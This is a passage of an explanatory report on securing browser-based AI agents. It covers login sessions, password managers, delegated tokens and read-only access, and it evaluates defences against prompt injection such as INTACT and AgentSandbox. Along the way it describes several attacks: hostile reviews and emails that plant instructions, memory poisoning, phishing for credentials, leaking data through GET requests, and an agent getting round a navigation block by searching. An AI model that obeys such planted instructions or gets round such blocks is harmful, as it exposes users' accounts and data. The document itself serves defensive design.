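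With a saved profile, the user signs in once inside the agent's container, and later runs reuse the login. Hussien's *Profiles* describes the process at Steel, a company that rents out browsers for agents. A person opens the remote browser, signs in, deals with two-factor codes and CAPTCHAs, and closes the browser. Steel stores the cookies, tokens and other state, which later runs load. The developer chooses whether each run saves its changes to the profile. Nobody has to take cookies out of the user's everyday browser, but the provider now stores a set of working sessions.

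### When one user gets another's session

Starting a fresh browser takes several seconds, so a company that runs many browser agents may keep a pool of running browsers and hand each one to the next request. tianpan.co's *Browser Agent Session Bleed* explains how this can go wrong. One customer's agent finishes its work in a sales database, and the browser returns to the pool with the login cookie still in it. The next customer's agent gets that browser, opens the same site and is inside the first customer's account. The logs show nothing unusual, because the page loaded and every click worked. The article is a personal blog post and gives no count of real incidents, but the mechanism follows from how cookies work.

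It is safer to destroy the whole browser context after each request and create a new one, because deleting the cookies between customers leaves other data behind. Sites also keep login tokens in other browser storage, and a service worker, a script that a site installs to work offline, can display the previous customer's pages without contacting the server. Autofill may put one person's address into another's form.

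A single user with both a company account and a private account at the shop can run into a smaller version of this, because an agent in a reused container would order from whichever was signed in. OpenAI tells users of its desktop browser to check the active account before they let ChatGPT continue. Agents that share one browser can also mix up tabs. In agent-browser, sessions that connect to the same Chrome differ only in which tab they have selected. If an agent's tab closes, the agent may continue in another agent's tab, unless the developer has turned on a strict setting that produces an error instead.

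### One memory behind two containers

Suppose the user sets up a work container and a private container and lets one agent operate both in a single conversation. The browser keeps the cookies separate, but the agent's interaction history covers both containers, so neither container prevents the agent from typing the manager's email into a form at the shop.

Hostile instructions can carry over the same way. A shop review that the agent reads in the private container might contain an instruction to look for salary figures once it is back in the company's systems. The shop has no access to the work container, but the agent does, and the instruction is still in its conversation. Two containers with one conversation still keep the agent out of accounts that are in neither, such as the bank, but they add very little protection between the accounts they contain.

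Long-term memory extends the problem beyond a single task. Atlas could save "browser memories", which were facts about the user gathered from browsing. OpenAI's examples included the user's favourite recipe site and the shops where the user buys tea. At launch, the agent couldn't read or write ChatGPT's general memories, but OpenAI's help page said it could use browser memories if the user had enabled them. These facts don't depend on cookies, so they can outlast the session in which the agent learned them, and a preference from personal browsing could turn up in a work task.

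Anthropic worries that an attacker could plant an instruction in an agent's saved memory or working files, which the agent would then load at every start, even in a new container. Brave shows users each memory that Leo proposes to save and lets them undo it. This helps against crude attacks, but it relies on users to notice when a harmless-looking sentence is an instruction.

To separate personas properly, a designer would have to give each one its own conversation, long-term memory and downloads folder, as well as its own cookies. In practice that means two agents, neither of which can see what the other has read, with a narrow channel for the few facts both need.

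### The laptop task in two containers

The laptop task needs accounts from both personas, and there are several ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | Accounts within reach | How the laptop model gets to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in the user's existing work and private profiles | All five | In the agent's conversation |
| One agent in a new container for this task | Company mail, expense system, shop | In the agent's conversation |
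| Two agents, each in a new container | Work agent: company mail and expense system. Shopping agent: shop | The user or a program passes it on |

Existing profiles are too broad here because the private persona includes the bank and the private mailbox. A new container for the task leaves both out. With two agents, a hostile shop review can no longer expose the company mail, because the agent that reads the review has never seen that mail and has no session there. The review could still cause the shopping agent to order the wrong laptop or send it to the wrong address.

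The receipt then has to go back to an agent that can read the company mailbox. A seller who can put text on the receipt could include an instruction for that agent. A cautious design would pass on only the date, the amount and the file, and attach the file without letting the model read it. Whether such rules can stop leaks in general is a broader question about tracking data between containers. The user also has to log in three times, perhaps with a code each time, to buy one laptop.

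### Choices that designers have not settled

A temporary container loses its sessions when it closes, along with anything an attacker has stored in it, while a lasting one saves the user from signing in each time. Steel's option to load a saved profile and discard the changes is a reasonable compromise, because it keeps the login but removes new cookies and planted files. But each run still begins with every account in the saved profile, so someone has to keep the number of accounts small.

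The choice between one container per persona and one per task depends partly on who sets up and maintains the containers. People already divide their browsing into work and private profiles, and two lasting containers would need little maintenance. A container for a single task can limit access more closely, but somebody has to know in advance which accounts the task needs. In the laptop task, the shop might send its receipt only to the private mailbox, and the agent would discover this after placing the order.

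It is also unclear who should move data between containers. If the user copies the laptop model across, they see exactly what moves, but they are doing part of the agent's job. A coordinating agent could do it instead, with a subordinate agent in each container that returns a few structured facts rather than whole pages. Anthropic sees promise in using subordinate agents to shield the main agent from untrusted text, but warns that the main agent may trust their reports more than it would trust a web page, which gives an attacker a new way to manipulate it.

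Finally, sites may block or challenge the agent's separate browser. OpenAI acknowledges that some sites block its cloud browser even when the same page works in the user's own. According to Hussien, saved profiles run into fewer CAPTCHAs because the site recognises a returning visitor, but he gives no figures, and Steel sells the feature. OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests, and *ChatGPT Work's cloud browser allowlisting* explains how website operators can recognise the signature and let the traffic through. The signature also makes the agent easy to block. An employer that admits only company laptops to its mail system may well refuse a remote browser. The user then has to do the work part of the task without the agent or let it use the browser on the company laptop, where all the other work sessions are open too.

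## How can an agent log in without holding the password?

The easiest way to get an agent past a login page is to give it the password. Large American banks have found outside agents working in customers' accounts, generally because the customers gave the agents their login details, Mills reports in *Scoop* (2026). A password shared this way is in the agent's interaction history, where a hostile page can try to get the model to repeat it. If a password manager fills in the login instead, the model never receives the password. The agent can still do everything the account allows, though, and only the site can provide a login with narrower access.

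### Secrets, sessions and tokens

People use the word "credential" for three things that work differently.

| | Login secret | Session | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Password, one-time code, private key of a passkey | Cookie that the site sets after login | String that the site issues to a particular program |
| What it allows | Opening new sessions | Almost everything the user can do on the site | Only the actions that the site attached to it |
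| How it ends | The user changes it (a one-time code expires by itself) | It expires or the user signs out | It expires or the user revokes it |

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The site has the public key, and the user's device or password manager keeps the private key and uses it to sign a new challenge at each login.

Hiding the login secret from an agent doesn't limit what the agent can do once it is logged in. If a password manager signs the agent in to the shop in the laptop task, the agent can't reveal the password, but it can still place any order. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, treat secrets and sessions as separate targets. One of their test attacks phishes for saved passwords, and another tries to steal live session tokens through a file upload. They found that resistance depended mostly on the model, and that a prompt with extra warnings helped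 only some models. A password manager that withholds the secret would address the first attack but not the second.

### How a password manager fills in the login

Chrome's agent can sign in through Google Password Manager. According to Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025), the user has to confirm first, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords.

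The company 1Password has published a fuller account of its own method. It first offered agent logins in October 2025 with Browserbase, which runs remote browsers for agents. In July 2026, it added an integration with Anthropic's Claude, for Macs only. 1Password describes the steps as follows:

1. The 1Password desktop app checks the code signature and publisher of the Claude app, and the user confirms the connection. This happens once.
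2. The Claude app registers each new agent session, and 1Password gives that session its own cryptographic keys. One session can't use the logins that the user approved for another.
3. At a login page, the agent requests a login for the site and may add a short reason.
4. The 1Password app shows the user the request and the matching logins. The user approves one, picks another or refuses.
5. The app sends the approved login through an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension, which fills it in only if the page matches a web address saved with that login.
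6. The agent stops reading the page while the extension fills in the fields, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it failed, the extension clears the fields before the agent looks again.

The agent learns the name of the login, the username, the saved web addresses and whether the attempt succeeded.

The user confirms the request with a fingerprint, which is safer than a button because an agent that controls the screen might be able to click one. 1Password also treats the agent's stated reason as untrusted and displays it as plain text, so the text can't imitate the app's interface. A hijacked agent could still write a plausible reason, and the user would have to notice that the login is unrelated to the task.

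The address check in step 5 protects against fake sites. A model may accept a page that looks like the shop, but the extension checks only the address. This is especially helpful when several agents share a task because, as Malla and Siby point out, each agent sees only part of the context and may be unable to judge whether a login belongs on a given domain. But a user who changes the saved address to match a phishing page would let the attacker steal the login. A user could do this by following 1Password's setup instructions, which say to make the saved address match the sign-in page and try again if the right login isn't suggested.

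The method handles usernames, passwords and the one-time codes that 1Password generates. It doesn't support passkeys, and buttons such as "Sign in with Google" may not work. The lack of passkey support is unfortunate because a passkey login never puts a reusable secret in the page, where the agent could read it.

### When the task ends

Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* says that access ends when the task is complete, which is true of access to the login. The extension keeps approved logins encrypted in memory and destroys them when the agent reports that it has finished or the browser closes, and after nine hours at the latest. The time limit matters because a hijacked or crashed agent may never report finishing.

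Deleting the stored login doesn't sign the user out of the site, whose cookie may last for weeks. 1Password lists the agent's actions inside a signed-in session as an accepted risk and leaves them to the agent's vendor. In the laptop task, the shop session could still be open the next morning, and an agent with a different job could use it without a request to 1Password.

A temporary container would help here, but signing out before closing it would be better still. Closing the container deletes only its own copy of the cookie. If an attacker has another copy, the site may keep accepting it until the session ends on the server.

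In October 2026, the company extended the method to more agents under the name 1Password for Agents. The partners include Meta's Muse, ChatGPT and Grok Bot. The Claude version uses per-session approval, but how often the user has to approve a login may vary by integration.

### Ways around the password manager

A password is exposed while it is in the page, even if the page masks it with dots, as the University of Washington tests found. 1Password addresses this by having the agent stop reading, which depends on the agent's software doing so. After submission, the site and any script running on the login page have the password. Some sites also display new secrets after login, such as backup codes or access keys for programmers. The password manager can't hide these because it has never handled them.

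Whether an agent can read a one-time code depends on how the user receives it. An authenticator app or password manager computes a code from a stored secret and the current time, so 1Password can fill it in without showing it to the agent. The disadvantage is that the password and the code then come from the same place, so the user's approval has to serve as the second factor. If the site emails the code, an agent with access to the mailbox can read it. Zenity's attack on Claude's extension got past a login check this way. The user usually has to provide codes sent by text message, unless the messages also appear in a browser tab.

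Account recovery is a bigger problem. Most sites let a user who has forgotten the password set a new one through an emailed link. An agent with access to the mailbox can request the link and choose a new password, which it then knows, however carefully the password manager hid the old one. A mailbox is therefore often more sensitive than the accounts that depend on it. In the laptop task, the agent should get the receipt from the shop's order page if it can, rather than from the private mailbox.

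Many sites ask for the password again before a sensitive change, such as a new email address, to check that the account's owner is present. A password manager that fills in logins for an agent can weaken this check. The confirmation page has the same address as the login page or a similar one, and a user who has just approved a login may well approve a second request without wondering why the password is needed again.

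An agent might also open the password manager itself, as Zenity's researchers got Comet to do with 1Password. Agentic Mode, which 1Password launched in July 2026 with the Claude integration, is meant to prevent this. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) explains that the extension locks down when a compatible agent takes over the browser, even if the user has never set up agent logins. The extension removes its suggestions, save prompts and notifications from the page so that the agent can't click them. The user can't use them either, and has to close the agent's tabs before using the extension to sign in elsewhere.

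Agentic Mode protects the extension against an agent that operates web pages. 1Password does not claim to withstand an attacker who can run programs under the user's account on the same computer, and a hijacked agent with a terminal would have similar access. Password managers are also attractive targets for attackers. In November 2026, 1Password disclosed a breach that exposed some customers' names and email addresses. The company said that no vault contents were compromised, according to MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026).

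### Tokens with fewer rights than the user

OAuth is the usual way to give a program limited access to an account. The program sends the user to the site's own login page, where the user signs in and sees which permissions the program requests. The site then issues a token that the program attaches to later requests. The program never handles the password, and the user can revoke the token without changing the password.

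OAuth expresses rights as scopes, which are short labels that each site defines. A shop might have an "orders.write" scope that lets an agent place orders but not change the account's password. This scope couldn't limit the price or specify the product. RFC 9396, an internet standard that extends OAuth, lets a program submit a structured description of what it wants to do, which can include an amount and a recipient. One of the standard's examples is a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant.

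Another standard, RFC 8693, lets a program exchange one token for another, such as one with fewer rights. A coordinating agent with a token for the whole shop account could exchange it for a token that covers one order, and give only that token to a subordinate agent. The server that issues the tokens has to take part in every exchange.

Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, avoid that step. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions to it without contacting the server, but can't remove any. This works through a chain of tags. HMAC is a function that computes a short tag from a key and a message, and nobody can feasibly work out the key from the tag. The server has a secret key K and issues a macaroon with the identifier id and the tag t₀. The holder then adds two restrictions:

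```
t₀ = HMAC(K, id)
t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "total below $900")
t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "expires at 15:00")
```

The holder passes on the identifier, both restrictions and t₂, and keeps t₀ and t₁. When the agent uses the macaroon, the server recomputes the chain from K. It accepts the request only if the result equals t₂ and the order meets both restrictions. To drop the time limit, the agent would need t₁, which it can't compute from t₂. The agent can add a third restriction the same way as before. The restrictions don't limit an agent that also has the original macaroon, so some other program has to keep the original.

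### One token for the laptop order

A shop that supported detailed requests could issue this token for the example task. The "act" entry comes from RFC 8693 and "authorization_details" from RFC 9396. Most of the fields inside the two permissions are invented, because RFC 9396 leaves each service to define its own.

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://api.shop.example",
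  "sub": "customer-48213",
  "act": { "sub": "shopping-agent-7" },
  "exp": 1796137200,
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "purchase",
      "actions": ["place_order"],
      "product": "ExampleBook 14",
      "max_orders": 1,
      "total_below": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "900.00" },
      "deliver_to": "saved-home-address",
      "pay_with": "saved-card"
    },
    {
      "type": "receipt",
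      "actions": ["read"],
      "orders": "placed_with_this_token"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first two entries identify the server that issued the token and the server that should accept it. The next two identify the customer and the agent acting for them. The token expires at 15:00 UTC on December 1, 2026. The agent can buy one laptop of the stated model for less than $900, send it to the user's home and read the receipt. It can't see earlier orders or add a delivery address. The shop signs the token, so changing any of these values would invalidate it.

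A thief who copied the user's session cookie could make purchases of their own, but with this token they could at most place the user's laptop order, or read the receipt if the order had already gone through.

The shop has to enforce all this when the agent places the order. It also has to record whether someone has already used the token, because the token can't store that information.

The "product" line is hard to fill in because the user didn't name the model in the task, and the agent finds it in the manager's email. The agent therefore needs to read the email first, with a separate permission for the company mailbox. If it then requests a token for whatever model it finds there, a forged email could decide what the token allows. The user, or a program that checks the sender, has to confirm the model before the shop issues the token.

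### Why most shops have no such token

A browser agent can't use this token on an ordinary web page, because the shop's pages check for a session cookie. The shop would have to build a separate interface for orders, or change its website to apply a token's limits to every click. It would also need a consent screen that customers understand. An agent that visits hundreds of shops would need them to agree on what "total_below" means, for instance whether it includes delivery.

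Retailers may not want to do this work for someone else's agent. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the agent in its Comet browser, citing security. Perplexity replied that Amazon really objected because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Both motives are plausible, and a token for a single purchase would address only the security concern, because the customer could still buy a product without seeing the shop's other offers.

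Financial firms have more reason to offer narrow access, because a mistaken transfer is expensive and it isn't clear who would pay for it. Even so, they mostly offer or plan read-only access, such as the connection for outside AI tools that the broker Charles Schwab is developing. For now, a careful shopper could approximate the token with a second shop account and a prepaid card loaded with $900. The agent would see no order history and couldn't overspend, although it could still buy the wrong thing.

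### Whose identity should the agent use?

The "act" line in the token identifies the agent acting for the customer. Without that line, the shop would see only the customer. RFC 8693 allows both versions. It calls the first delegation, where the token names both the user and the program, and the second impersonation, where the program is indistinguishable from the user.

Google proposes that a company's agents inherit the rights of the employees who use them. Chrome Enterprise extends the employer's access rules to these agents, so if an employee isn't allowed to export certain data, the agent isn't either (Berschadski, 2026, *Future Mode Part 2*). This prevents an agent from having more rights than its user. It is also easy to introduce because the company has already written the rules and nobody has to create new accounts.

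However, the employee's rights are only an upper limit, and the laptop task needs a small fraction of them. Chrome does separately limit the agent to sites relevant to the task. Inherited rights also leave the same gap in the records as Windows agent accounts do. Chrome's history labels the background pages that an agent opened, but the site's own records may show only the employee.

1Password argues that an agent should have its own identity. Cohen and Culea call agents "a new class of identity" that needs governed access, as people and machines do. According to 1Password (2026), each agent in 1Password for Agents proves its identity with its own digital key before it can request a login. But the agent proves its identity to 1Password, not to the website, which still receives the user's password and opens the user's session.

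Mitchell (2026), in *1Password launches privileged access tools for AI agents*, describes the company's product for employers, which goes further by creating an account when someone requests access, restricting it to one task and deleting it afterwards. The agent has only the rights that the task needs, and the system's logs can show its actions separately. This works where the employer controls the system, but a customer can't create a temporary account on a shop's website unless the shop supports it.

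Google sells a browser for companies and 1Password sells identity management, so each recommends what it can supply. The delegation form in RFC 8693 looks better than either position alone, because a site that knows both the user and the agent can give the agent only the rights that the user has and the task needs, and can record the action under both names.

### Should the site know that an agent is acting?

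According to Mills, many banks can't tell whether the user directed an agent's activity, and one executive said it was hard to tell an authorised agent from a rogue one. Several banks now restrict outside agents, and Morgan Stanley has begun to block them, although it says it hasn't seen rogue agents on its platforms. A password manager doesn't remove the banks' objection, because most of them require people to log in to their own accounts, and an agent that logs in breaks this rule even if it never sees the password. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Schwab blocks Meta's Muse. Muse is one of the agents that 1Password has promised to log in.

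Disclosure was also part of Amazon's case against Perplexity. Browsers normally identify themselves to sites with a line of text called the user-agent string. Comet's string didn't reveal when the agent was active, so Amazon couldn't use it to block the agent. In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the order on August 4, holding that the user was accessing Amazon's computers and that the agent was "a tool, not a person" (quoted in Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard*, 2026). The court left that ruling in place in September.

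The ruling concerns only a preliminary order under computer-access laws, and Amazon can still argue that agents break its terms of service. The court also relied on how the agent connected to Amazon. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the user's own browser communicated with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only sent instructions to that browser. An agent in a cloud browser connects from the vendor's machines, so the same reasoning might not protect its vendor. In a 2016 case involving Facebook, the same court held that a platform may shut out a third party even if users willingly gave that party their passwords.

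W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026) sets out three duties that a user agent owes its user: protection, honesty and loyalty. The document is a Group Note Draft by W3C's Technical Architecture Group, a work in progress that neither W3C nor its members have endorsed. It defines a user agent broadly enough to include AI systems that act on websites for a person. The duty of honesty requires the software to tell the user what it is doing, but the draft includes no duty to tell the site.

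Loyalty to the user could be a reason for an agent not to identify itself, since the draft puts the user's interests above those of any other party, and a site may block an agent that does. Identifying the agent could also compromise the user's privacy. Some people use an agent because they find web pages hard to operate, so announcing it could hint at a disability. But the draft also lets a user agent help its user make a credible commitment to a site in return for a service. An agent that identifies itself and accepts a spending limit in exchange for access seems to do this.

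Such an exchange is possible only if the site can grant partial access. A bank that can recognise an agent but can't limit its access will probably block it, which gives the customer a reason to prefer an agent the bank can't recognise.

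## Can an agent read an account without being able to change it?

In the laptop task, the agent has to change something in the shop and the expense system, but it only has to read the company mailbox. A read-only view would let it find the manager's approval without being able to delete, forward or send anything. It is harder to build than it sounds, because websites don't separate reading from acting very cleanly:

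- Opening a message usually marks it as read, which changes the mailbox.
- A link in an email may unsubscribe the user or confirm a change as soon as the page loads.
- Some sites send a search with the same kind of request that they use to place an order.

### Taking away the agent's controls

The simplest method is to remove the agent's ability to click and type. The model gets the text of a page and returns an answer, much as the assistants in Firefox and Edge did in the University of Washington's tests. This works well for summarising a page the user has already opened. But to find the manager's message among thousands, the agent has to search the mailbox and open results, so it needs at least some controls.

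Restricting only some of an agent's browser controls doesn't work well, partly because the same click can do different things on different pages. Limits on navigation are unreliable too. When Meng and colleagues blocked direct navigation to Hacker News, an agent built with Browser Use got there by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result. An agent that can open addresses but not click can still make changes, for example by loading an unsubscribe link.

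### Allowing only requests that read

A browser can instead examine its outgoing requests. Each request has a method that indicates the kind of operation the browser wants, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit data for the site to process. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) defines a method as safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the browser neither requests nor expects a change on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe. The distinction exists partly so that software can restrict automated use of the other methods when it handles untrusted content, as a browser agent does. A browser could therefore let the agent's tabs send only requests that use safe methods.

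However, the definition covers what the browser requests, not what the server does in response. Some side effects are harmless, such as an entry in the server's log, but Fielding gives the example of editing software that uses addresses such as "page?do=delete". The standard requires the site's owner to disable such an action for safe methods, but the browser can't tell whether the owner has done so. An unsubscribe link that takes effect when it loads gets through the filter for the same reason. If the link instead opens a page whose confirmation button sends a POST request, the filter blocks that request.

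The filter also blocks harmless requests. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) explains that many sites use POST for searches because a long query may not fit in a web address and servers are more likely to log addresses than the content of a request. Nobody can tell that such a request is only a search without knowing the particular site. The standard, published in June 2026, adds a method called QUERY, which carries the search terms in the request's content and is safe by definition. A read-only filter could let QUERY through, but this helps only on sites that adopt it.

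The filter can keep a message unread if the mail page uses a separate POST request to record that the user opened it, but not if the server marks the message as read when it delivers the text. Some web applications use POST even to load their contents, so the agent would see an empty page. Others open a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection that usually begins with a GET request. A filter that checks only the request method would allow the connection and everything the page later sends through it.

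### Permissions that the site enforces

The site is best placed to enforce a read-only rule because it defines what each request does. For example, Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists one Gmail permission for reading mail (gmail.readonly), another for seeing only metadata such as sender and subject (gmail.metadata), and others for changing or writing mail. According to Nylas' *Gmail API OAuth scopes reference*, sending mail also requires a different permission, and Gmail returns an error if a program tries to send without it.

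A program with read-only permission for a mailbox can search it and fetch a message without marking it as read, because marking it would be a change. Links in the message are only text to the program, since its access token doesn't open web pages. The limit holds even if an attacker has taken over the model or the agent's software has a bug, because the mail server enforces it.

European payment law similarly treats reading a customer's bank account and initiating a payment from it as separate services, so a budgeting app can have permission to read the account but not to make payments. Many workplace systems offer read-only access, such as a "viewer" role on a document or permission to read one shared mail folder. A role has a practical advantage over a token because it works on the site's ordinary pages. If a browser agent has its own account with a viewer role, the site will block any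 change it tries to make, wherever it clicks.

A read-only permission limits only the access it grants. If the agent also works in a browser where the user is signed in to the mailbox, it can still delete messages, so the user must remove that session too. The permission can also be much broader than the task. Google's *Gmail API scopes* advises developers to choose the narrowest permission possible, but none of the Gmail permissions on the restricted list covers just one sender or folder. The closest option may be the permissions for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail. An unofficial list, *Google Workspace · OAuth*, includes one that lets an add-on view messages while the user is interacting with the add-on.

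### Working from a copy

The user can also export some data and give the agent the file. Nothing the agent does to the file affects the account. This isn't true of a copied browser profile, because its sessions are live. The agent can easily search the exported file without marking any messages as read. If it also has a browser, it can still open links it finds in the file.

A copy's safety depends mostly on how much of the account it contains. Giving the agent a PDF of the manager's message is about as safe as access can get. Giving it an export of the whole mailbox is worse than read-only permission in one respect, because the mail provider can't revoke the agent's access to a file or record which messages it read.

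A separate, trusted program can limit the agent's access further. It reads the account and gives the agent only the answer to a narrow question, such as which laptop the manager approved.

| Method | Marking a message as read | Links that act on loading | Searches sent by POST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clicking or typing | Happens if the agent can open the message another way | Act if the agent can open addresses | Unavailable |
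| Safe methods only | Depends on how the mail site works | Act | Blocked |
| Read permission from the site | Prevented | Act only if the agent also has a browser | Replaced by the site's own search interface |
| Copy or export | Can't happen | Act only if the agent also has a browser | Unnecessary |
| Selected facts | Depends on how the component reads the mail | Stay hidden from the agent, unless the component releases them | Left to the component |

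### Reading is enough to leak data

None of these methods alone stops the agent from disclosing what it has read. If a hostile message gets the agent to open an address on the attacker's server with the laptop budget appended, the attacker receives the budget. The agent has only sent a GET request, which counts as safe because it doesn't ask the server to change anything. Fielding warns about an ordinary version of this, in which a search form that uses GET puts sensitive information into the address. A filter that allows GET and blocks POST therefore leaves open one of the easiest ways to steal data.

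Google seems to regard reading mail as a greater risk than sending it. According to Nylas, Google puts gmail.send in its "sensitive" category and gmail.readonly in the stricter "restricted" one. This makes sense because an attacker who can read password-reset links can take over the user's other accounts without changing the mailbox.

One response is to control which addresses the agent may open, as Chrome does when it checks addresses the model has generated. Another is to show the model less information.

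### What the model sees of a page

A filtered view removes parts of a page before the model receives it, such as a card number field, a frame containing an advertisement, or every message except the manager's. The filter's targets depend on the form in which the agent receives the page.

| Form | What it exposes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Everything visible, including advertisements and the preview lines of other messages | Hidden text, most link addresses, anything further down the page |
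| Page code (DOM) | Hidden text and form fields, link addresses, sometimes the characters of a masked password | The page's visual appearance |
| Accessibility tree, the description that browsers provide for screen readers | Names and roles of buttons, links and fields, including labels that don't appear on screen | Scripts, hidden form fields and other hidden parts |

A screenshot protects the agent from invisible instructions, but it's hard to reliably remove a private detail from an image. Page code is easier to filter but contains much more that needs filtering. The accessibility tree is a reasonable compromise for reading, although it can mislead an agent that fills in forms, because the browser also submits hidden fields that aren't in the tree.

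All three forms omit where the content came from. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, notes that a third party's advertisement and the shop's own checkout button both reach the model as plain text. The browser's own records are also incomplete. If an advertising company's script adds a button to the shop's page, the browser treats the button as part of the shop.

### Deciding on one element at a time

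Iqbal's paper, published in October 2026, describes a system called INTACT that restores this information. Before a page loads, INTACT adds a script that records which other script creates or changes each element. It combines these records with the page code and the accessibility tree, then uses rules to label what each element can do. For example, a link can take the browser to another page, while a paragraph of text can't do anything.

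On 1,270 real home pages, the browser's standard method attributed 10% of the average page's elements to third parties, while INTACT's method attributed 22.7%. Across all the pages, the standard method missed 58.7% of third-party elements, including about nine in ten of those that accept text or submit forms. A filter that hides only frames from other sites would therefore leave a lot of third-party content visible to the agent.

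INTACT also changes how the model reads a page. It splits the page into chunks, has the model pick the one that matters for the task, and then shows the model that chunk's elements one at a time. For each element, the model gets the user's request, the element's own code and a list of the operations chosen so far, such as "type" or "click", but not the text of any other element. The model then decides whether the task needs this element and what to do with it. The program around the model carries out the decision only if the element supports that operation, and it asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

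This limits attacks such as a note on a comparison page that tells AI assistants to open Insurer B's quote instead of Insurer A's. A conventional agent reads the note with the rest of the page and may click the wrong link. INTACT's model reads the note only when deciding about the note itself, which has nothing to click.

Iqbal tested this on 1,091 of the pages, with one planted attack on each. He told the model to follow injected instructions, so the test measured what a fully compliant model could still do. A conventional planner, which received the whole page at once, followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through, and these could at most produce a request for the user's consent. Most of these attacks were instructions to use the attacker's own element, typically a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form.

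The results on disclosure are more relevant to a read-only view. In 546 of the attacks, a planted field asked the agent to type in data from elsewhere on the page. The conventional planner copied the data in 345 cases and INTACT in none, because the model never saw the data while it was deciding about the field. (In one case it guessed the first word.)

The drawbacks of isolation are harder to assess. Iqbal reports that it disrupted 3.7% of tasks, or 40 of the 1,091, but this counts only tasks where a model acting as judge approved the conventional plan and rejected INTACT's. The judge reached a verdict on both plans in only 611 tasks, and 40 is about 6.5% of those. The same model made and judged the plans, and nobody carried them out, so we don't know how many tasks would have succeeded. Isolation also raised the median planning time from 2.5 seconds to 83. Iqbal estimates that running model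 calls in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version.

INTACT in its current form would struggle with the laptop task. The model can't compare values in different elements, so it couldn't check which of three similar laptops costs less than $900. It also can't copy the laptop's model name from the manager's mail into the shop's search box, because the values it types come from the user's request. Some other component would have to add the name to the request.

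The consent rule also has a gap for webmail. INTACT trusts whatever a site's own servers and scripts deliver, and a webmail site's servers deliver messages from strangers. A link in a hostile email would therefore count as the site's own content, and INTACT could click it without asking the user.

### A data minimiser between two agents

INTACT limits the information given to the model for each decision. AgentSandbox, the design proposed in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025), limits the information available to an agent over a whole task. A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, the system creates a short-lived agent that does the work and is then discarded. A data minimiser between the two selects the facts from the profile that the short-lived agent needs. If releasing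 a fact looks risky and not clearly useful, the minimiser withholds it, and the system may ask the user to justify the disclosure.

A firewall checks messages to and from outside services against a fixed format and a set of rules. A response filter then examines the short-lived agent's result before the persistent agent receives it. Any instruction an attacker plants in the short-lived agent's conversation normally disappears with that agent.

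Zhang and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. AgentSandbox reduced the average success rate of attacks from about 44% to 4.3%. (The paper's text gives 58.84% for the undefended agent, but that is the average rate at which the agent completed its task under attack.) When there was no attack, the agent completed 82% of its tasks with AgentSandbox and 84% without it. With a simpler defence, which removed every tool that a task didn't seem to need, 8.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 71% of its tasks.

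These numbers are promising, but they cover the whole design, so we can't tell from them how much the minimiser contributed. The agents called well-defined tools rather than operating web pages, and the main test used only one style of attack. The minimiser also relies on a language model's judgment, which the system tries to improve by revising the model's instructions after each round of tasks.

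A mailbox doesn't fit this design well either. A user's profile contains facts the user supplied, such as a phone number or a dietary restriction, but anyone can send the user mail. The persistent agent holds the most information, and if it reads the inbox to find the approval, it may also read hostile text.

### How much of the manager's mail?

The agent that orders the laptop could receive the whole mailbox, the manager's message or only the name of the laptop.

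| What the agent receives | How to arrange it | What it could leak | What it might lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole mailbox | Read permission from the mail provider | Every message, including login codes and reset links | Nothing |
| One message | The user picks it, or a program finds it by sender and subject | The manager's remarks about the budget, and any earlier mail quoted below | A correction in a later message |
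| Model name | A trusted component reads the message and releases one field | The name of the laptop | Conditions, such as the amount of memory |

Access to the whole mailbox is far more than this task needs. For someone ordering one laptop, picking the message by hand is probably the best choice. It takes a few seconds, and the user can check that the message came from the manager. A company that handles many such orders might prefer a component that releases only the name.

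The component would use a read-only permission to find the message, check the sender and extract the name. If it uses a language model for this, that model should have no other tools, so that a hostile message can mislead it about the laptop but can't make it send anything. The component should accept only names from a list of products, perhaps the company's own catalogue, because an attacker could use a field that accepts any text to pass an instruction to the shopping agent.

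### What a narrow view costs

Releasing only a single field can leave out important information. Suppose the manager wrote, "Take the ExampleBook 14 with 32 GB, or last year's model if it's sold out." A component that releases only "ExampleBook 14" would omit the memory size and the alternative, and the agent may order the wrong version. The designer could add a field for each of these, but can't predict everything a manager might write. Letting the agent ask for more information would help, but a hijacked agent could ask too, so someone has to decide in advance which questions the component will answer.

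How old a copy can safely be depends on what is in it. A delivery address may stay correct for years, but a manager might withdraw an approval an hour after giving it, and an agent working from a saved message wouldn't notice. The component could check the mailbox again just before the order, but this requires live access to the mail just as the agent is about to spend money. The check seems worthwhile for a $900 laptop, but not for a box of pens.

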